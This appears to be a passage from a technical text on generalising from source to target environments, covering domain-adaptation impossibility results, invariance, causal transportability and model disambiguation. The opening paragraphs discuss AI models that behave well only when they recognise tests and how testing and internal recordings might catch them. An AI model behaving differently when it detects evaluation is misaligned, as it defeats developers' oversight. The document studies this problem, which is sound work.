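Tests can expose even a model that behaves well only when it recognises them, if it fails to recognise some of them. If a model recognises 99 per cent of tests and behaves badly in the rest, a thousand tests would catch it ten times on average. A model that misbehaves only when the signs of real use are very strong would be much harder to catch, although it would also pass up many chances to misbehave.

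#### Evidence from inside the model

Developers can also record a model's internal activity while it answers. Santos-Grueiro argues that these recordings could distinguish models that give the same answers. For example, one model might compute an answer directly, while another first processes signs of testing and uses them to choose between two kinds of answer. The recordings add a new kind of source result, much as the clinic with the one-box form could learn more by asking patients how much pain remained.

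Two networks can differ in internal activity without differing in goals. For example, reordering a network's hidden units changes recordings of its activity but not its behaviour. A model may also detect that it is being tested without changing its answer. Santos-Grueiro therefore does not claim that current interpretability methods can provide robust guarantees. Before relying on an internal signal, a developer would need evidence that it predicts behaviour outside the tests, first in models whose behaviour there is already known.

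## Do target inputs without outcomes remove the barrier?

Developers often have many inputs from the target but not the right answers. A hospital can log every question that staff ask a model, but needs a pharmacist to judge which answers are correct. *Domain adaptation* combines unlabelled inputs like these with labelled examples from the source to train a classifier for the target. Such a learner is not source-confined, so Chen and colleagues' theorem does not directly cover it.

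Target inputs without outcomes can help a great deal if the team is unsure only about which cases will come up. Suppose three kinds of case lie in a row, have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and are equally common in the source. The team wants a rule with a single cut-off, which can get only two of the three kinds right. The target contains the middle kind and one of the end kinds, in equal numbers. Source data can't show which end kind the target contains, and a team that guesses wrongly will misclassify half the target. A single target input from either end is enough to show which it is. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general version of this case.

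Target inputs help much less when the uncertainty is about the labels. From a weather record, the tyre buyer could learn how cold the road will be in January, but not how any tyre grips on it. With unlimited labelled source data and unlabelled target data, a learner would know how often each input occurs in the source and in the target, and the label of every input that occurs in the source (Dong, Liu and Mao, 2025, *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). It still wouldn't know the labels of inputs that occur only in the target.

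### Ten inputs and two labellings

Suppose there are ten inputs, numbered 1 to 10. The source contains only the odd numbers, all labelled 0. The target contains only the even numbers, which the learner receives without labels. The even numbers have label 0 in the *matching world* and label 1 in the *alternating world*.

The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so its choice of classifier has the same distribution in both, as in Chen and colleagues' proof. A classifier that gives label 1 to two of the five even numbers has an error of 2/5 in the matching world and 3/5 in the alternating world. For any classifier, the two errors add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more.

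Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used pairs of this kind to examine three assumptions that researchers had relied on:

- *Covariate shift*: the inputs may change, but the labelling rule is the same in both environments. This is often reasonable. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of X-rays from similar but different machines, which would probably lead doctors to the same diagnosis.
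- *Similar inputs*: the source and the target contain roughly the same mix of inputs.
- *A good shared classifier*: some classifier has a low error in both environments.

The last two depend on the set of classifiers that the learner considers, which here is the set of cut-off rules. A cut-off rule gives label 1 below some number and label 0 from that number upwards, so two such rules disagree on an interval. The *divergence* between source and target is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any such interval. The *joint error* is the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single rule can achieve.

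Covariate shift holds in both worlds, because no number occurs in both environments. The inputs are also similar. The numbers of odd and even inputs in any interval differ by at most one, so the divergence is 1/5, and with a thousand of each it would be 1/1,000. Covariate shift and similar inputs together are still not enough to remove the barrier, because they don't guarantee a good shared classifier. The joint error is 0 in the matching world but 1 in the alternating world.

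Ben-David and colleagues prove that, for any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling makes the target error at least one half with probability at least one half. This follows from the same two-world argument, applied to the probability of a large error instead of the average error.

### A good shared classifier without similar inputs

Another construction keeps the joint error low and lets the source and target inputs differ. Inputs range from 0 to 100, and the source spreads over them evenly. Source labels are 1 below 97, 0 from 97 to 99, and 1 above 99. All the target inputs lie above 99, where Ben-David and colleagues again alternate source points with target points, so the target labels could be all 1 or all 0.

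If the target labels are all 1, the rule that gives label 1 everywhere makes no errors in the target and is wrong on 2 per cent of the source. If they are all 0, a cut-off at 97 makes no errors in the target and is wrong on 1 per cent of the source. Each case therefore has a classifier that does well on both source and target, and covariate shift holds in each. The learner still can't distinguish the two cases, and the same lower bound on its error applies.

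A team would at least get a warning in this case, because the unlabelled inputs show that the whole target lies in a strip that contains only 1 per cent of the source. It would get no such warning from the ten numbers.

Ben-David and colleagues point out that the source doesn't have to exclude target inputs. For any given sample size, it could contain every target input with a probability so small that the learner will almost certainly see none of them. Unlimited source data would eventually reveal the labels, so this version is a problem of sample size, not identifiability.

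### Reweighting the source examples

A popular adaptation method gives more weight to source examples that resemble target inputs. In the strip example, a learner that does this ignores everything below 99. The remaining source examples all have label 1, so it gives label 1 to the whole target. An ordinary learner minimises source error, so it puts the cut-off at 97 and gives label 0 to the whole target.

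| Target labels | Target error, ordinary learner | Target error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 100% | 0% |
| All 0 | 0% | 100% |

The data are the same in both rows, so the team cannot tell from them whether to reweight. Ben-David and colleagues first present the failure in a simpler form, where the same points have label 1 in the source and 0 in the target. A defender of reweighting could fairly object that this violates the covariate shift assumption, but alternating the points satisfies it.

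Reweighting gives the right answer if covariate shift holds, the source covers the target and there are enough data. According to *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019), the resulting estimates vary a lot from sample to sample, and the source typically doesn't cover the target when inputs have many features. Even if the source did cover the strip above 99, only about 100 of 10,000 source examples would fall there.

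### A bound with one term that nobody can measure

Similar inputs and a good shared classifier are enough when they hold together. For every classifier h in the set that the learner considers,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + divergence + joint error.

Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, gives the bound in this form. To prove it, let h* be the best shared classifier.

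1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus the probability that they disagree in the target.
2. The probability that they disagree in the source differs from this by at most the divergence.
3. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so this probability is at most the source error of h plus the source error of h*.

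Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to the joint error. With a source error of 3 per cent, a divergence of 4 percentage points and a joint error of 2 percentage points, target error is at most 9 per cent. The proof doesn't assume covariate shift. It also doesn't require the learner to adapt, so a team can train the classifier without the target inputs and use them only to estimate the divergence.

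The team can measure source error with labelled source examples and, if the set of classifiers isn't too rich, divergence with unlabelled inputs. But joint error depends on the target labels, and Redko and colleagues note that estimating it usually takes some labelled target data. For the ten numbers, the rule that labels every number 0 has a source error of 0, and the divergence is 0.2. The bound on its target error is 0.2 in the matching world and 1.2 in the alternating world, where it is useless. The team can't tell from unlabelled data which bound applies, so the non-identifiability lies entirely in the joint error.

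#### Making the inputs look alike

Many methods train a network to transform the inputs so that source and target look the same. This reduces the divergence but can raise the joint error. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 in the upper half. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 in the lower half. A classifier that gives label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both environments.

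Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so the divergence is zero. But each point now has opposite labels in the two environments, so every classifier's two errors add up to 1, and reducing the source error increases the target error. If the target labels had been reversed, the same transformation would have worked perfectly, and the unlabelled inputs would have been the same.

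The same paper proves that a trade-off is unavoidable when a label is more common in one environment than in the other. Suppose 10 per cent of source patients and 50 per cent of target patients are ill. If the transformed inputs have the same distribution in both environments, any classifier that uses them predicts illness at the same rate in both. Its error rates in the two environments must then add up to at least 40 percentage points.

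### Knowing the form of the labelling rule

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* states that a guarantee under covariate shift requires either overlapping inputs or a known form for the labelling rule. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the right knowledge about the rule makes overlap unnecessary. Source inputs lie on a short vertical line, and target inputs lie on another to its right, at an unknown height. The learner knows that a straight boundary passes through the midpoints of both lines and separates the two labels. The unlabelled target inputs reveal the height of the second midpoint, and a single labelled source example away from the boundary reveals which side has label 1. The learner can then classify the target perfectly, even though the source and target inputs do not overlap.

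Distance between source and target inputs can also be misleading. In another of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle, and a line through its centre separates label 1 from label 0. All directions of the line are equally likely, and the source covers one quarter of the circle. If the target is the opposite quarter, the learner can label it perfectly, because opposite points always have opposite labels. If the target is a neighbouring quarter, even the best possible learner with unlimited data has an average error of 12.5 per cent, because the line crosses that quarter half the time and the learner can't tell where from the data. This average is over all directions of the line, so the problem isn't limited to a worst case.

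Sometimes the learner doesn't even need the target inputs. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, presents a theorem by Ge and colleagues about models that have the correct form and whose parameters the source data can identify. Under certain conditions, fitting such a model to n source examples in the ordinary way, without reweighting, gives an excess loss in the target that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The theorem doesn't cover models of the wrong form, such as Rowan's straight line through data from a quadratic function.

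### Overlap and the size of the sample

Under covariate shift, the target labels are identifiable if the source covers the target well, but learning them may still take an impractical amount of data. Ben-David and Urner (2012) prove this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, using a setting that looks very easy. The source has N equally common inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0. The learner knows that the target contains only one of these halves, so one labelled target example would be enough to label the whole target.

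Without one, the learner has to find a target input that also appears among its labelled source examples. If there is no such match, the data look the same whether the target labels are 0 or 1. This is like waiting for two people in a room to share a birthday, and it takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of N. For a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below one half, the source and target samples together must contain at least

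√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples. Black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels have 2^64 possible values. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the learner would need more than 3 billion examples.

Real image labels are less arbitrary than this, since similar images usually have the same label. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) shows that this kind of smoothness helps only to a limited extent. If each input has d features between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels are at least 1/L apart, a similar bound holds with (L + 1)^d in place of N. For L = 3 and d = 20, with the same ε and δ, the version in Redko and colleagues' survey gives a bound of about 812,000 examples.

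Ben-David and Urner also prove that unlabelled target inputs can take the place of labels. Their method assumes that the learner knows a set of classifiers containing one that is perfect in the target, that labels change only across gaps of a certain width, and that the source covers the target well enough. It has three steps:

1. Divide the space of inputs into small boxes.
2. Discard every source example in a box that contains no target input.
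3. Choose the classifier that best fits the remaining source examples.

Discarding examples prevents the learner from losing accuracy in the target to fit parts of the source that never occur there. The number of labelled examples it needs then depends on how rich the set of classifiers is and how well the source covers the target, but not on the number of possible inputs. The unlabelled sample must be large enough to include inputs from nearly every box that matters. If labels don't change within a distance of 0.1 and ε and δ are again 0.1, Urner's formula gives about 35,000 unlabelled inputs as sufficient for two features and about 760 million billion for ten.

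## What further information removes the barrier, and at what cost?

Chen and colleagues' theorem applies when two possible worlds look the same in the source environment, each has a different best choice in the target, and the policy is based only on source data. A learner escapes the barrier if any of these conditions fails. Results from the target remove the last condition. Another source environment may distinguish the two worlds, and a well-founded assumption may rule one of them out. A new option that does nearly as well as the best choice in both worlds reduces the loss from not knowing which world is the real one. More tests in the original source environment don't help, because both worlds produce the same results there.

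### Trying the candidates in the target

A few results from the target environment can show which world is true, even when unlimited source data cannot. Suppose the clinic in Bellot and colleagues' example knows that either world A or world B is true. Among patients on the second drug, treatment 0 cures 20 per cent in world A and 80 per cent in world B. The clinic gives treatment 0 to an odd number of these patients and concludes that world B is true if most recover.

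With five patients, this rule goes wrong in world A if three or more recover. The probability is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8 per cent. It is the same in world B, where the rule goes wrong if three or more fail to recover.

| Patients tried | Chance of picking the wrong world | Worst-case regret per later patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.24 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.12 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.06 |
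| 5 | 5.8% | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 0.02 |

The figure of 0.24 comes from the clinic's best hedge.

How much the clinic learns depends on which treatment it tries. Treatment 1's cure rates, 80 per cent in world A and 40 per cent in world B, are close enough that after five trials, even with the best cut-off, the clinic picks the wrong world 26 per cent of the time if world A is true.

If world A is true, a patient's chance of recovery is 60 percentage points lower on treatment 0 than on treatment 1, so five trials of treatment 0 lead to three fewer recoveries on average. The clinic's worst-case result is still better with the trials than with hedging if it has at least 14 such patients to treat in total.

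So few trials are enough only because the clinic is choosing between two very different worlds. Many other worlds fit its source data, including some in which the treatments are almost equally good. If the true recovery rates were 60 and 50 per cent, and the clinic knew nothing about them beforehand, it would need to try each treatment on about 130 patients to have only a 5 per cent chance of picking the worse one, but the wrong choice would also do less harm.

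Sometimes nobody should run the trial, because a bad result would itself be the disaster the clinic wanted to avoid, such as a death from a drug interaction. In other cases, the outcome takes decades to appear, or the target environment doesn't exist yet, such as an icy road in August.

A trial may also fail to reproduce the target environment. In the inflation example, one year of 6 per cent inflation would not distinguish the two worlds, because people would still expect 2 per cent. To learn which world it is in, the government has to keep the policy going until people expect 6 per cent, and by then it has adopted the policy. A small, closely supervised trial of an AI system has a similar weakness if the system can detect the supervision.

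### Several experts with the same goal

A learner that has no access to the target environment may still have access to more source environments. Extra sources can narrow the bounds on a treatment's recovery rate, for example, and Tang and colleagues' models were less sensitive to rewording when trained on five prompt templates than on one. Extra sources help most when they distinguish between possible worlds that look identical in the first source.

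The gamble from the discussion of goals is an example. An agent chooses between a sure option worth 1.4 and a gamble on outcomes A and B. When A and B are equally likely, an observer can't tell whether both are worth 1 to the agent or A is worth 2 and B nothing. Suppose the observer also watches the agent choose when A has a 60 per cent chance. The gamble is still worth 1 under the first reward function but 1.2 under the second, so the agent takes the sure option 60 per cent of the time under the first and 55 per cent under the second. By measuring that rate, the observer can identify the reward function and predict which option the agent prefers when A has a 90 per cent chance.

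This takes about 1,100 observed choices if the observer accepts a 5 per cent chance of error. If A were chosen 51 per cent of the time in the second environment instead of 60, it would take about 110,000. Two environments that barely differ are therefore enough to identify the reward in theory, but they may require too many observations to be useful in practice.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition. The experts maximise long-run reward plus a bonus for varying their actions. With one expert, the observer can assign any long-run value to each state and then find a reward that explains the behaviour. In a grid with 100 squares, this leaves 100 numbers undetermined.

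A second expert with the same reward in a different environment adds constraints. There are now 200 unknown values, 100 for each expert. Each of the 400 combinations of a square and a move gives one equation, because both experts' behaviour must imply the same reward there. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable, up to a constant added to every reward, if and only if these equations leave just one number undetermined. Adding that constant never changes which behaviour is best.

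In a grid experiment, observing two experts was enough to remove the barrier when random moves replaced one expert's intended moves 40 per cent of the time and the other's 20 per cent of the time. Two experts with the same rate of random moves were also enough if they discounted future rewards differently.

No number of experts is enough if part of the environment changes independently of everything else, including what the agent does. Suppose an agent gets a bonus whenever the wind blows from the north. It can't influence the wind, so the bonus never affects its choices, and an observer can't detect the bonus from its behaviour. But missing the bonus is harmless in any target environment where the agent still can't influence the wind.

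Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition that is enough for choosing well in a particular target environment. Every reward that fits the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour there exactly when observing another expert in the target would not narrow down the reward further. In a windy grid, observing four experts who faced different winds was enough to find the best policy under new wind patterns, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of business investment, observing two firms facing low volatility was enough to predict a firm's behaviour under much higher volatility.

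Besides extra observations, the method requires two things of the observer, who must know how actions change the state in every environment, including the target, and must assume that the experts share one reward. Two commuters in different cities may behave differently because their buses differ or because they want different things, and treating them as experts with the same goal ignores the second possibility.

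### Relations that stay the same

Data from several environments can also show which patterns are stable. Suppose that a digit's shape predicts its label 80 per cent of the time in each of two sources, while its ink colour predicts the label 95 per cent of the time in one and 85 per cent in the other. Ink colour is the better predictor in the combined data, but its relation to the label changes between the sources, so a cautious learner would use shape.

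Saengkyongam, Pfister and colleagues (2023), in *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, call the underlying condition *full invariance*. A set of variables satisfies it if the outcome's distribution given those variables is the same in every environment. Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed tests for it in 2016, which an analyst can apply to each possible set of variables, keeping the sets that pass.

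This doesn't work directly on images, where the useful variables are not single pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes learning a representation of the input (a list of computed features) for which the same classifier is optimal in every source environment. Its theory covers linear representations, and the number of environments required grows in proportion to the number of parameters in the representation. Two environments were often enough in the paper's experiments, but it gives no guarantee for nonlinear representations, including ordinary neural networks.

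*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a more precise count of the environments needed when the data follow a linear model. If d features have an unstable relation to the label, invariant risk minimization needs more than d suitably varied environments to guarantee that it excludes them. With d or fewer, a representation that uses unstable features can pass the method's test and have a lower source error than the best representation that uses only stable ones.

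Two unstable features, such as colour and background, can have a sum that looks stable. Suppose the two labels differ by 3 units in colour and 1 unit in background in one environment, and by 1 unit in colour and 3 in background in another, with the same amount of noise throughout. The sum of the two features differs by 4 units in both environments, so it looks stable. A third environment, where the labels differ by 1 unit in each feature, would show that the sum is unstable, because it differs by only 2 units there. With ten unstable features, a team would need at least eleven environments, and it may not know how many unstable features there are.

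#### Stable treatment effects

Full invariance is often too strong a requirement. In one hospital, 50 per cent of patients with a symptom might recover without a drug and 60 per cent with it. In another, where patients are healthier, the figures might be 70 and 80 per cent. The recovery rates differ, but the drug adds 10 percentage points in both hospitals, which is enough information for a doctor to choose it. Saengkyongam and colleagues call a set of variables *effect-invariant* if, once those variables are known, the effect of each treatment is the same in every environment.

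They use such sets to choose treatments in a new environment where they can observe patients but not outcomes. Their policy does at least as well there as the best single treatment for everyone, provided that:

- at least one effect-invariant set exists
- every set that is effect-invariant in the sources is also effect-invariant in the target.

Their policy also has the best worst-case improvement over a fixed treatment, across all targets with the same mix of patients, under one more assumption. In at least one of these targets, the variables outside some effect-invariant set must be of no further help in choosing a treatment. Otherwise, ignoring those variables could waste useful information.

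Saengkyongam and colleagues tested the idea on data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial of a phone app that encouraged short walks. Up to five times a day, at times the users had chosen, the app randomly sent a suggestion or sent nothing. The researchers treated each of 27 users as an environment. No set of variables passed the test for full invariance, but five sets passed the test for effect-invariance. Every set that included how often people used the app failed, so this variable is probably a poor basis for deciding when to send suggestions to a new user.

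Passing means only that the test did not detect a difference. Two of the five sets passed narrowly, with p-values of 0.08 and 0.09 against a threshold of 0.05, and might well have failed in a larger trial. The trial had also ended, so Saengkyongam and colleagues had to evaluate their policy in simulations based on the trial's data. In these simulations, the policy generalised better to new users than one based on all the variables.

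Even with unlimited source data, we would still need the condition about the target. A drug could add 10 points in a thousand hospitals and do harm in the next. Harm is less plausible if the next hospital resembles the first thousand, but that resemblance is a further assumption.

### Assumptions about causes

A learner can also rule out worlds by making assumptions about what causes what. A *causal diagram* expresses these assumptions with arrows between variables. A missing arrow is a strong assumption because it rules out even a small direct effect of one variable on another.

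Suppose the clinic draws a diagram in which nothing hidden affects both blood pressure and recovery. Setting a patient's blood pressure to a given level would then lead to the same chance of recovery as if the patient had already been at that level. In the source, treatment 1 has the better record among patients with good blood pressure, so the clinic would choose it for everyone on the second drug.

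The diagram fits the source data perfectly, but it is wrong in both world A and world B, where the patient's kind affects both variables. A clinic that relied on it would make the right choice by luck in world A, but would lose 0.4 recoveries per patient in world B. The clinic could not detect the error from its own data, which are the same in every world it is considering. The diagram allows a choice but adds no evidence, so the clinic still needs a reason to believe the diagram, such as a known biological mechanism or an earlier experiment on blood pressure.

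Jakobsen (2021) points out in *Causality and Generalizability* that nobody can infer causal effects from purely observational data without some assumptions that those data could not refute. For example, the equation Y = γX + noise might describe how rainfall and river levels vary together, but concluding that changing X would change Y requires a further assumption about the mechanism.

#### Transporting a result

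The theory of *transportability*, developed mainly by Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl, lets an analyst use diagrams to work out when results from one environment apply in another. The analyst marks which mechanisms may differ between the two environments. The theory then shows whether and how the analyst can calculate the effect in the target from the available data.

In a simple case, a drug raises the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in people under 60 and lowers it by 10 points in older people. The drug was tested in a city where 80 per cent of patients were under 60, so its average effect was a gain of 22 points (0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10). In another city, only 20 per cent are under 60. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the average effect there is a loss of 2 points (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 10). Doctors in the second city should not give the drug to everyone, and they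 can work this out from their patients' ages without local outcome data.

The calculation fails if the cities also differ in something that changes the drug's effect, such as diet. An analyst who suspects this can add diet to the diagram as a possible difference. The theory may then show that the target effect is not identifiable from the available data, in which case the analyst at least knows what to measure next.

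Causal rules may also change from one state to another, so a causal diagram drawn from data on one state could be wrong in another. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) questions the common assumption that one fixed set of rules applies everywhere. It describes an agent that experiments to find out which rules hold in which states, and reports good results in unfamiliar settings on simulated tasks and with a robot arm.

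#### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent cannot adapt to a large enough range of changes without causal knowledge. This holds for any training method, even though modern AI systems rarely start from an explicit causal diagram and some of them adapt well to new conditions.

The agent knows what has changed and has to choose well without retraining. The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices by finding the exact point at which a change makes the agent switch decisions. Suppose an agent predicts whether a machine will fail and scores a point for being right. An engineer tells it that someone will break the machine with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. If p is the machine's ordinary chance of failure, the best prediction switches to "fail" when q + (1 − q)p exceeds one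 half. An agent that switches at q = 0.375 is behaving as if p were 0.2.

The engineer can then repeat the test with the cooling fan off. If the agent now switches at q = 1/6, it is behaving as if p were 0.4. Its choices therefore reveal that turning off the fan doubles the risk. Richens and Everitt show that, in almost all environments, enough questions of this kind reveal every causal relation that bears on the agent's score. If the agent's choices are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

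This result shows how much information an agent needs to get past the barrier in many environments at once, but it does not remove the barrier. Richens and Everitt point out that rewarding an agent for adapting will not help if its training data don't identify the causal model.

A learner with one target environment usually needs much less information. The clinic only needs to know which treatment is better when blood pressure is good. The theorem also assumes that the agent copes with changes to every relevant variable and that its decisions do not affect the environment. It therefore covers prediction but not tasks such as steering a robot, although Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to them. *General agents contain world models* (2025) studies the related case of agents that can pursue many new goals rather than adapt to many new environments.

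### Training models to disagree

A team that has already narrowed the possibilities to a few models needs far fewer results from the target environment to choose between them than it would need to learn the whole task from those results.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose a method for doing this, called DivDis. In their running example, every cow in the source photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a network could learn to recognise either the animal or the background. DivDis has two stages:

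1. Train one network with several outputs, called *heads*. Each head has to label the source photographs correctly, but the heads' predictions on unlabelled target photographs have to be statistically independent of one another.
2. Find the target photographs on which the heads disagree most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

A single labelled photograph of a cow in the desert might be enough to choose between a head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background. The method trains the heads to be independent because a head trained only to contradict another could use the same feature and reverse the answer.

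The number of labels needed depends on how clearly the heads differ, not on how hard the task is to learn. Suppose there are two heads and two possible labels, and the better head is right on 80 per cent of the photographs where they disagree. If a person labels five of those photographs, chosen at random, most of the labels will match the worse head 5.8 per cent of the time, as in the clinic's trial.

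Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs. In the source, waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4 per cent accurate, compared with 34.8 per cent for two models trained separately and combined. Using labels to choose between two separately trained models gave only 36.0 per cent, so most of the benefit came from making DivDis's heads differ. On this task and a similar one with faces, DivDis with four target labels did better than two methods that trained on 128.

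The results were less impressive on CelebA, a standard collection of celebrity photographs. DivDis scored 55 per cent on the hardest group, while the best existing method scored 81 per cent when tuned with information about the groups. Without that information, the existing methods scored 41 per cent or less.

#### Finding enough different models

A few labels can help a team choose the best head only if at least one head is good. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) illustrates the problem with images made of four tiles: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In the source, any one tile is enough to predict the label. In each of four targets, only one tile still matches the label. An ordinary network's predictions were almost perfect when that tile was the digit, but no better than guessing when it was the vehicle or the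 house number.

Teney and colleagues train several models at once and penalise any two that respond to the same small changes in an image. A second penalty keeps the models from relying on changes that would never occur in real images, such as a difference in one isolated pixel. Without this second penalty, even 1,024 models did not make good use of all four tiles. With eight models and further training that combined their features, the best model for each target was nearly as accurate as one trained on data from that target.

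They also applied the method to Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images in which the task is to spot tumours in samples from hospitals absent from training. Accuracy at the new hospital was 68.4 per cent with ordinary training and 82.5 per cent with the best model from their method. Reaching this figure, or those for the tiles, requires picking the best model every time, and source accuracy did not indicate which model was best. The best model for one new hospital was typically not the best for another, so labels from a hospital other than the target might not help much either.

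Choosing a model required few labels. When Teney and colleagues set aside 1 per cent of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, the models' accuracy on these had a correlation of 0.9987 with their accuracy on all of them. A hospital that can have a pathologist label a few hundred images may therefore be able to choose a model well, even if it could never label enough to train one from scratch.

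A person can sometimes choose between models without any target labels, by looking at what each one responds to. In another test, Lee and colleagues paired a picture of a digit with a picture of a vehicle, and image maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew the task was about vehicles could pick the right head from a single source image. That knowledge has to come from outside the data, as it does when someone draws a causal diagram.

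#### Declining to answer

If nobody can choose between the models in advance, a system can use them together and decline to answer when they disagree. This combined system is a new candidate, like the compromise tyre that was nearly best on ice in both worlds.

In the earlier example, two networks disagree on 10 per cent of target inputs, and one of them is always right but nobody knows which. A team that has to pick one can't guarantee an expected regret below 5 percentage points. If the system instead passes those inputs to a person who always answers correctly, at a cost per input equal to a tenth of the harm of an error, the regret is 1 percentage point whichever network is right. If asking the person costs more than half the harm of an error, choosing a network by coin toss gives a lower expected regret.

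The person's answers are also data from the target environment, so after a few referrals the team will know which network to trust and can stop referring these cases. But referral works only when the decision can safely wait. A clinic can usually postpone a routine decision, but a car at speed can't wait a minute for someone to decide what it should do at a difficult junction.

It also depends on the models disagreeing on the inputs where the rules that fit the source give different answers. The 50 language models that Qin and colleagues trained without the crucial sentences all followed the same wrong rule, so a system built from them would never have asked for help. Training the models to differ makes this less likely, but a team can't tell from the models' agreement alone whether it has found every rule that fits the source. It can check for shared errors by also labelling a random sample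 of the inputs on which the models agree. If the models are wrong on 5 per cent of those inputs, a sample of 60 will include at least one error about 95 per cent of the time.
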